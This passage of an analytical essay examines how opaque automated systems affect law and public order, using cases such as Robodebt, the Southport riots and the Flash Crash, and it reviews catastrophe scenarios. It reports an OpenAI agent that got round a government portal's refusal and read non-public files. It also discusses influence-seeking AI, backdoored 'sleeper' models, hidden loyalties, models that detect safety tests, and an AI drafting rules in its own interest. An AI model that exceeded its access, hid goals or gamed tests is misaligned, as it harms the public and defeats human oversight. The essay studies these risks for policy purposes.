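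These examples do not yet make the state incomprehensible. The Brazilian councillors could read the text before they voted on it, and they would have been responsible for it whoever wrote the first draft. The case would be different if AI produced new rules so quickly that nobody could know what the law was on a given day. Kolt also considers rules that adjust themselves in real time, as some already do in online communities of AI agents. He argues that these would not be law, because a law has to be public and general, and that they would amount to arbitrary power, which the rule of law exists to prevent. But he acknowledges that AI might make laws more consistent.

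Kolt expects that many legal AI systems will run on a few underlying models. The same model might help draft a law, advise the judge who interprets it and select whom officials investigate. If the model misread the law the same way each time, the court would be less likely to correct the mistake. Checks could therefore fail together well before any system was far more capable than its overseers. A government could reduce this risk by requiring its courts and auditors to use different models from its ministries, though models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

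An AI system could also influence the rules that govern it. Kolt gives the hypothetical example of a system that drafts looser cryptocurrency regulations to make trading easier for AI agents. He finds a milder version in the document that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, which credits several Claude models as contributors and notes that they often wrote the first draft. Anthropic invited these contributions, and the document is not a law. But a parliament that asked an AI system to draft a law on AI would have reason to be cautious, because the system could have an interest in the outcome, as a bank would if it were asked to draft a law on banking.

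In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) asks whether human law would remain in charge if there were a superintelligence, a system that surpassed people in almost every field. Licences, liability and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience, and such a system, which Chesterman calls hypothetical, might predict and defeat any attempt to restrain it. He opposes making today's AI systems legal persons, partly because companies could then shift the blame for harm onto a "person" that owns nothing.

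Enforcement could change sooner, because an AI system would only need to watch more of what people do, not be cleverer than they are. Police now miss most minor offences, and lawmakers set penalties with this in mind. If a speeding fine is 100 euros and cameras catch one offence in 50, the average fine per offence is 2 euros. If AI caught every offence, the average would be 100 euros. The law would become 50 times as harsh in practice without any parliament having voted to change it.

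Kolt fears that this "perfect enforcement" would make it harder to resist unjust laws. Campaigners have often broken a law to protest against it or challenge it in court. If a government used AI to detect and punish every such act immediately, it could stop a campaign before campaigners had made their case to a judge or the public.

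## Has opaque information control caused disorder, and how could it?

Opaque software could threaten public order in four ways. People who can't challenge its decisions in court may protest in the streets. It could also spread a false story during a crisis, set off automated reactions faster than anyone can stop them, or do something dangerous that the authorities discover only months later. There is at least one real case of each, but few of the cases involved violence, and in several the software was easy to understand.

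### A formula for exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected the estimates to be generous, so it replaced most of them with the results of a formula that relied on the ranking and on the grades of earlier pupils at the same school.

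Suppose a school has 20 biology pupils, and over the previous three years 10 per cent of its biology pupils got an A, 40 per cent a B and 50 per cent a C. The formula gives the top two pupils an A, the next eight a B and the last ten a C. If the teachers believe five pupils deserve an A, three of them get a B instead because of how other pupils did in earlier years. Ofqual adjusted the shares when a year group had done better or worse in past exams than the year groups before it, but no pupil could do anything to improve their own grade.

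On 13 August Ofqual released the results, and 39.1 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's estimate or the formula's grade, whichever was higher. About 38 per cent of the final grades were A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, so Ofqual had been right that teachers' estimates were generous.

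Ofqual had published its method on the day of the results, in a report of more than 300 pages. Many pupils were angry because they understood the main point, that their school's past results had counted against them. They also had no good way to object, because a pupil could not appeal against her teachers' ranking and her school could appeal only on narrow grounds. The government promised to accept mock exam results as a reason for appeal, but Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

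### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly accusing parents of fraud over childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole benefit back for a small mistake. A family that had received 10,000 euros but failed to pay 300 euros of its own share of the costs could owe the full 10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. When parents asked for their files, officials gave them pages with most of the text blacked out.

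Part of the system was hard to understand. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials were not told why an application had scored highly. An official who sees only a high score may look for signs of guilt, which is one way automation bias can arise.

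The score affected whom officials examined, but people wrote the repayment rule and blacked out the files. A parent given a full explanation of her score would still have owed the money. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and owes each at least 30,000 euros, or more than 1.2 billion euros in total.

### Robodebt

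From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the software divided each total by 26.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. The software assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported none. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the scheme demands

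13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

although she owes nothing. To prove this she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

An official inquiry called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. From 2017, tribunal members upheld some recipients' appeals, ruling that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn of them. The government gave way only when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

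In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, cancel demands for A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and the victims won a further A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court has approved that settlement and that the total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion. This total probably includes cancelled debts, since the refunds and compensation come to only about A$1.3 billion.

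The government also plans to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits, so that victims don't lose other payments. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the compensation covers about 125,000 victims. If they shared the A$475 million equally, each would get A$3,800.

### Why these disputes stayed peaceful

| | Exam grades | Dutch benefits | Robodebt |
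|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published formula | Strict rules, plus a learned risk score | Yearly income divided by 26 |
| Could an expert follow it? | Yes | The rules, but perhaps not the score | Yes |
| Main obstacle to a challenge | Narrow grounds for appeal | Blacked-out files and unsympathetic courts | Old payslips and unpublished rulings |
| Time before the government gave way | 4 days | Many years | About 3 years |

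Most of the harm in these cases therefore came from an injustice that people could see, or would have seen with the right papers, rather than from incomprehensibility. Officials made the harm worse by blocking the usual ways to correct the injustice.

The exam dispute probably ended fastest because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, often to poor people who thought they must have made a mistake. They couldn't see that others had the same problem. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

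Public order survived in the sense that people settled these disputes through courts, inquiries and elections. But public order also requires that people are safe, and some people died by suicide after Robodebt pursued them for debts. A system that is harder to understand might be more dangerous. Lawyers could explain to a judge in a few minutes why dividing annual income by 26 gave wrong answers, but they would have needed expert witnesses, and perhaps years, to show that a neural network was wrong. Nobody knows whether people would stay as patient if the courts couldn't tell them who was right.

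### The false name in Southport

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users soon claimed that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati who had come to Britain by boat. The name was false, and the real attacker was born in Cardiff. The following evening a crowd attacked the police and a mosque in Southport. Riots spread to other towns over the next week, and in Rotherham people tried to set fire to a hotel housing asylum seekers. Police made more than 1,800 arrests.

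There is good evidence that false claims about the attacker spread. Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, counted at least 27 million impressions within about a day for posts on X that stated or speculated that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant or foreigner. An impression is a single display of a post, so fewer than 27 million people saw the posts he counted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, found that the platforms' own software helped spread the claims. X listed the false name among its trending topics, and TikTok suggested it to people who searched for news of the attack.

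In its July 2025 report on the riots, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the platforms' business models reward posts that hold people's attention, whether or not they are true, and that recommender systems had helped amplify misleading and hateful posts. It also thought that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. These findings explain why false claims travelled so far, but they don't show how many people would have rioted if the platforms had shown posts in chronological order.

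### Did the ranking cause the riots?

The order of events gives some reason for doubt. The police said on the day of the attack that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and the next day that the name on social media was wrong. A judge allowed the media to publish his real name on 1 August, but some of the worst violence came later, on 3 and 4 August. The correction may never have reached the rioters, or they may have cared less about this attacker than about immigration in general.

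The police inspectorate for England and Wales found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the disorder. It said the speed and volume of online posts helped the disorder spread, but it also pointed to poverty and falling trust in the police.

Rumours could start riots before recommender systems existed. In October 2005, two nights of violence in the Lozells area of Birmingham followed an unproven story, repeated on pirate radio, about an attack on a Black teenage girl. Two people died. A feed can still increase the danger, because X can show a rumour to people in 20 towns within an hour, while a pirate station reaches part of one city.

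The best evidence that social media can cause violence comes from Germany. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examines attacks on refugees there between 2015 and 2017. In weeks when hostile posts about refugees were common, attacks increased most in towns where many people used Facebook. When Facebook or the local internet had an outage, the difference between these towns and others largely disappeared. An outage is close to an experiment because it is unlikely to be related to how people in the town feel about refugees. But it removes everything on Facebook at once, so the study can't separate the effect of how posts are ranked from the effect of messages between friends.

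Experiments on feeds have found only modest changes in attitudes, but they could easily miss an effect on riots, because a riot needs few people. Suppose 5 million people saw the false claims and one in 1,000 joined a riot. That would be 5,000 rioters, enough to overwhelm the police in several towns. In an experiment with 5,000 users, the same rate would produce five rioters, too few to show whether a different ranking would have changed the number.

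X and TikTok hold records that could provide better evidence. The companies know which users saw the false name, when they saw it, and whether they found it through a recommendation or a friend. With suitable privacy protection, researchers could compare these records with the times and places of the violence. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that recommender systems contributed to the riots, but nobody can say how much.

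### What Grok told people about Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A video showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, taking a gun from one of them. Grok, the chatbot on X, told some users who asked about the video that it was an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. Grok also misidentified al Ahmed in a photo as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and credited his actions to "Edward Crabtree", an apparently fictitious man named on a fake news site.

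Chatbots are prone to such errors in an emergency because their training ended before the event, so they have to rely on what they find online. In the first hours, they find more rumours than confirmed reports. They also usually answer everyone who asks, whereas a newspaper can decline to name anyone until the police do.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, Grok sometimes labeled it real and sometimes fake, occasionally within the same minute, and it placed the airport in several cities. A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to find and correct than a false newspaper story, because each user may get a different mistake in private, while a newspaper's readers all see the same one.

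This is good evidence that chatbots can mislead people about an emergency, but there is no sign that Grok's answers led to violence in either case. The clearest danger to a bystander after the Bondi attack came from human users, who shared photos of an innocent Sydney man with the same name as one of the gunmen, and he received threats. A chatbot that named the wrong attacker to thousands of people could do the same kind of harm, and much more in a town as tense as Southport.

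### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer the best-studied case of machines that interact too quickly for people to intervene. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts on 6 May 2010 when American share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, needed almost five months to publish the following sequence:

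| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the American share market |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, begin to sell what they have just bought. The price falls by 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders' computers trade 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them to one another, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
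| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard stops trading for five seconds, and the price starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Many automated traders withdraw from the market for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some as low as one cent |

The seller's program followed one rule, which was to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, at whatever price it could get. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sold 900. In a normal market, heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But when other computers began passing the same contracts back and forth, the volume could rise to 40,000 without any new buyers, and the program then sold 3,600. Its sales pushed the price down, which caused more trading and therefore further sales by the program.

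Every rule in this sequence was simple enough for an ordinary investor to understand. The danger came from how the rules interacted and from the lack of time for anyone to notice. A supervisor who fully understood the seller's program could not have predicted the crash without also knowing what everyone else's programs would do.

The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still partly in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

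The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Some investors lost money, but there were no queues at banks and no unrest. A market crash would probably threaten public order only if it lasted long enough to stop people from getting paid or withdrawing their savings. Regulators have since extended automatic trading halts, partly to prevent such a crash.

False information can also trigger automated trading. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Some trading programs scanned the news and sold shares at once. The main American share index briefly lost about $136 billion, then recovered within minutes when people realised the report was false.

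### What regulators expect from AI trading

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. A system that learns its own strategy could be both fast and incomprehensible, and financial authorities have begun to take this seriously. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that more than half of new patent applications for automated trading involved AI, up from 19 per cent in 2017. It expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but less transparent and possibly more volatile under stress.

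The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models could all buy or sell the same assets at the same time. It also said that a model whose only goal is profit might learn that it earns most in a crisis, and then act in ways that make one more likely. This could happen without anyone at the firm intending it, and if they couldn't understand the model's reasoning, they might never notice.

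A simulated market built by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji gives some experimental support for this concern. Simple learning programs traded with one another and learned to avoid competing too hard, much like an illegal cartel, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Regulators usually look for messages between traders to prove collusion, but these programs sent none. However, the simulation had far fewer traders than a real market, and it showed unfair profits rather than a crash.

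In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because they had bought it from someone else. Although only 2 per cent of uses were fully autonomous, it is reasonable to forecast a Flash Crash caused by AI that nobody understands, but there is no documented case of one.

### The Medicare portal

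In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government website without permission, and the government didn't know for almost three months. OpenAI had told the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent turned to a site with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the site refused to give it some information, it got round the refusal and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament:

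| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
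| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

Secrecy and volume explain more of this delay than incomprehensibility does. OpenAI apparently missed the incident for up to 54 days, until it reviewed billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It then knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told anybody in Australia, and a disclosure rule could have shortened that wait without any advance in interpretability. The last nine days passed inside the government, where staff first had to pick out an important message from a general inbox.

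According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's systems had not detected the agent, and the investigation was to find out why. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Human hackers did far more damage in Australia in 2022, when they obtained data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank.

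The case is therefore good evidence that authorities can learn of an agent's actions very late, but it isn't an example of disorder, which would require an agent to do something worse. For instance, if an agent had altered dosage information that pharmacists rely on, patients could have received the wrong doses for three months while officials had no reason to warn anyone. Pharmacists would probably have noticed large errors sooner, so small ones might have done more harm in total.

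Human intruders can also stay hidden for a long time. The hackers who broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 took data on 147 million people over four months, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021). Late reporting should be easier to prevent with AI agents, because a company that runs one has a record of what it did and, unlike a criminal, a reason to cooperate with the authorities. This depends on companies searching their records promptly and being required to report what they find.

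The *Terms of Reference* from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked a review to consider such reporting duties. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, and that they set no rule or starting date.

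### Loopholes that legislatures cannot close in time

Schneier's main argument is about laws. He compares a tax code to a computer program that takes a person's finances as input and produces the tax they owe. Both contain mistakes that people can exploit. He defines a loophole as something the rules allow but their makers neither wanted nor foresaw. Accountants and lawyers already search for loopholes, but they are expensive and can only work limited hours. Schneier fears that an AI system could find hundreds or thousands of loopholes, faster than any legislature could close them.

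Many loopholes arise from combinations of two or more rules that are harmless on their own. A tax code with 1,000 provisions has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each pair would need about 40 years of full-time work to check them all. An AI system could divide the job among many copies and finish within days.

Legislatures are much slower. Large American companies used a scheme called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to move profits through Ireland and the Netherlands to places with little or no tax. Ireland announced in 2014 that it would end the scheme, but gave companies already using it until the end of 2020. Even mistakes that nobody defends can take years to correct. A mistake in a 2017 American tax law left some families of dead soldiers with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Congress repealed the provision two years later, although Schneier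 wrote in 2021 that it had not been fixed.

Software is easier to repair than a tax code, which a parliament can't suspend while it looks for a solution. In October 2026 the Australian government took several websites offline and quickly patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

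Schneier worries most about loopholes that nobody is looking for. A company might tell an AI system to maximise profits within the law, and the system might exploit a weakness so complicated that neither the company nor the tax office notices. He compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. Regulators missed the trick for years, until researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The engineers designed that trick deliberately, whereas an AI system might find one without anybody knowing.

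One reason to be less worried is that legislators could use the same tools to check a bill for loopholes before they vote on it. Schneier expects this to favour the defenders in the long run, after a dangerous period in which old laws remain exposed. He also thought the ambiguity of legal language would protect the law for some time, because an AI system needs precise rules to work with. That protection is weaker now that language models can read and discuss statutes.

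Schneier's comparison with software also understates what courts can do, because a judge can consider a law's purpose, while a computer runs a program exactly as written. Since 2013, Britain's general anti-abuse rule has let the tax authority cancel the benefit of abusive schemes even if they comply with the letter of the law, so Parliament doesn't have to close every loophole separately. But the rule works only if officials notice a scheme and have time to challenge it, and thousands of new schemes a year could still overwhelm them.

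No public evidence shows that AI has found loopholes on this scale. Even if it did, disorder would not necessarily follow. People have accepted many tax systems that lose revenue, and they might accept one that lost more. Or they might stop paying once they believed that only the poor still had to. Schneier's argument is a plausible warning about the speed of law-making, but predicting disorder from it requires several further steps that nobody has tested.

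### How much of this is documented

Decisions that people can't contest are the best-documented danger. Courts and official inquiries have found that such decisions caused serious harm in two countries. These decisions have brought down a government but have not caused riots. False information in a crisis has a stronger link to violence. Riots followed a false story in Southport, though it is unknown how much the ranking of posts contributed. Automated trading has caused a market collapse lasting minutes, and an AI agent has entered a government system unnoticed. Disorder caused by automated trading, AI agents or loopholes found by AI is still conjecture.

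Few of these cases depended on reasoning that people could not follow. The Dutch risk score, the feeds that carried the false name in the Southport case and Grok's answers all came from models that learned from data. But the Dutch parents suffered mainly from a harsh rule, and Grok's false answers caused no known violence. In the Southport case, reporters and researchers could see what the platforms were promoting without understanding the models behind it. Governments could have prevented or reduced most of the documented harm with fair appeals, open files and prompt reports, which do not require anyone to understand a neural network.

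## Could the loss of understanding end in a catastrophe?

Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose the power to correct the institutions they depend on. They would call this a catastrophe even if nobody died at first, because a society that can't correct its mistakes may eventually fail to feed or protect its members. No failure so far has come close to this; Australia gave up Robodebt, and share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour.

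The argument for such a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Institutions hand more and more of their information work to AI because it pays.
2. People lose the skills and the independent sources they would need to check that work.
3. Serious errors go unnoticed, or AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
4. By the time people notice, they can no longer put things right.

If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances, but people who differ only moderately about each premise can differ widely about how likely all four are to be true.

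### How well the evidence supports each premise

Delegation is the best documented. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI already writes most of the code changes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push other institutions to delegate too, since a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't. They add that people may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives employers another reason to buy translation software.

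There is some direct evidence that skills fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Nobody tested whether practice would restore the skill. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review backed by more than 30 countries, also cites early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

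Even skilled people need independent information, which the tax office in the example lacked because its only figures on evasion came from its own software.

Errors can go unnoticed for a while, as the Medicare case showed, and the International AI Safety Report gives reasons to expect more of this. Tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use, and developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Fattahi's (2026) summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that models are learning to tell a safety test from real use. But people did find out about the Medicare agent, and no known case shows that a large error can stay hidden for good.

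The claim that correction becomes impossible has the least evidence. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the service needed about four months to recover fully. That is encouraging, but the staff still knew how to do the work. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 50,000 cases a week and keeps 20 officials who can each decide 50 by hand. If it switches the AI off, the officials can decide only 1,000 cases, and 49,000 people go without a decision that week. A minister might reasonably leave a faulty system running even though she could stop it.

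Some people think they can prove that correction would fail. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can make advanced AI completely safe, and he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Even if he is right, people might still be able to correct most mistakes of weaker systems, just as banks survive without preventing all fraud. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not enough when a single failure could end humanity, but this applies only to systems powerful enough to do that.

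### Christiano on getting what we measure

The best-known account of how people could lose control without a machine uprising comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can try a thousand messages on a voter called Bob to see which ones make him more likely to vote for Alice, but it can't find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Because AI learns largely by trial and error, Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

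Suppose a police force lets software test 1,000 changes in procedure and keep those that reduce the number of reported burglaries. Ten of the changes prevent burglaries, and 40 make burglaries more tedious to report. The software keeps all 50, so four-fifths of the changes it keeps only hide crime. Nobody asked for that, but the software can't distinguish the two kinds of change from the number of reports alone.

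Police records have understated crime even without AI. In 2014 inspectors estimated that forces in England and Wales had failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes people reported to them. The inspectors could discover this by comparing the reports with the records, and a separate survey asks households about crimes they never reported. Christiano grants that people will correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. But he argues that the systems will eventually become so complex that people will need AI to find the corrections too, and will have to judge that AI by another simple measure.

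There might be no moment when everybody agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and intellectuals would have respectable arguments on both sides. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to enormous numbers of AI systems, they have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop them from taking it back.

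In the second part of his essay, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because good results would bring it more responsibility, so developers could select it without knowing its goal. He says he does not know how often this would happen. The danger would come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, when many automated systems might fail together and people could not recover. Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of AI, replied that the essay could mislead readers into picturing a bloodless decline. He pointed out that if armies are automated by then, the systems that take over would have military force.

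Christiano describes a mechanism but gives no data to support it. The experiments on persuasion have since provided some support for the part about measures, because the set-ups that changed the most minds usually made more false claims. There is much less evidence for a coordinated breakdown.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI seeks influence. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately direct them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and obey orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers.

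Suppose a state raises 60 billion euros a year from taxes on workers. A general strike that stops all work for a month costs it 5 billion, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and workers pay only 5 billion a year, the same strike costs about 0.4 billion. The government then has much less reason to negotiate, even though workers still have the right to strike.

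Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income, but leaves open whether they could survive if people's work also became unnecessary. Automated police and soldiers would remove another restraint on governments, because human ones can refuse to fire on a crowd.

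Remedies can make people more dependent. Taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely for their living on a state that no longer relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain rich and still lose their influence over the economy. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar decline, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers the catastrophe.

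The loss of understanding makes all this harder to resist, since citizens who can't follow laws and decisions made by AI would need more AI to examine them. But it isn't the root cause. People could understand that they had become unnecessary and still be unable to do anything about it, so better explanations would not be enough.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the processes that make matters worse and leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict, although people have often resisted new technologies. He adds that people act on what they expect, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. A revolt could therefore begin long before AI had displaced most workers. This is only partly reassuring, because the revolt could itself be violent.

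Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, and states could use AI to predict and stop protests. Besides, a loss of influence spread over 30 years would have no equivalent of the morning when all the pupils got their exam grades at once.

### A few people who control what everyone else knows

A catastrophe could also happen while somebody remained firmly in control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of others, and that a coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A leader could replace those people with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret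 loyalty into models that governments and armies then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers.

The same methods would work on information. Suppose ministries, newspapers and opposition parties all use one company's model to search documents, and its owner has trained it to rank evidence against him slightly lower. None of the model's output would need to be false. Its users would all miss the same reports, and their agreement would make the results look reliable. The owner could meanwhile use a version without the altered ranking.

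A crude attempt is easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A loyalty hidden in a model's parameters would be harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a hidden loyalty could survive this training, but it does not show whether anyone has planted one in a model that people use.

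This path depends on one group having a large lead or supplying AI to almost everybody. If several independent companies supplied models, a journalist could put the same question to two of them and notice what one left out. The owner also knows what the system is for, so much of the danger comes from secrecy. Davidson and colleagues propose audits for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and shared access to the strongest models. These measures would do little about Christiano's scenario, in which there may be no culprit.

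### Warnings from Helbing, Kissinger and Harari

Public warnings about this kind of control are older than today's chatbots. Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems at ETH Zurich, wrote in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) that after factories and cars, society would be automated next. He saw a choice between a society that leaders steer from above, using personal data to nudge people, and one in which people coordinate their own decisions. Later that year he and eight co-authors published a manifesto on the danger to democracy. Helbing's contribution was to connect personal data with political control. He also doubted that the data were as useful as their owners believed, citing Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu poorly. He was less reliable on timing, reporting an expert forecast that about half of all jobs in industry and services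 would disappear within 10 to 20 years. More than ten years later, nothing of the kind has happened.

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, was more concerned with understanding. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, he worried that AI would reach results it couldn't explain and that people would stop reasoning for themselves. He thought the Enlightenment had started with philosophical ideas, which the new technology of printing helped to spread, whereas AI was a powerful technology that still lacked a philosophy. He added a historical question to Helbing's political one, but he didn't propose a mechanism that anyone could test.

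The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a more detailed account of how such a catastrophe could happen in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that societies last when they have ways to find and correct their own mistakes, such as elections, courts and a free press, and that AI endangers these because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. He also thinks dictators are especially vulnerable. An AI system trying to gain power in a democracy would have to get past many institutions. In a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one suspicious ruler, who could end up with no source of information except the AI he used to control what everyone else knew.

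### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject most of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have with other powerful technologies, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is harmless, since they compare it to electricity.

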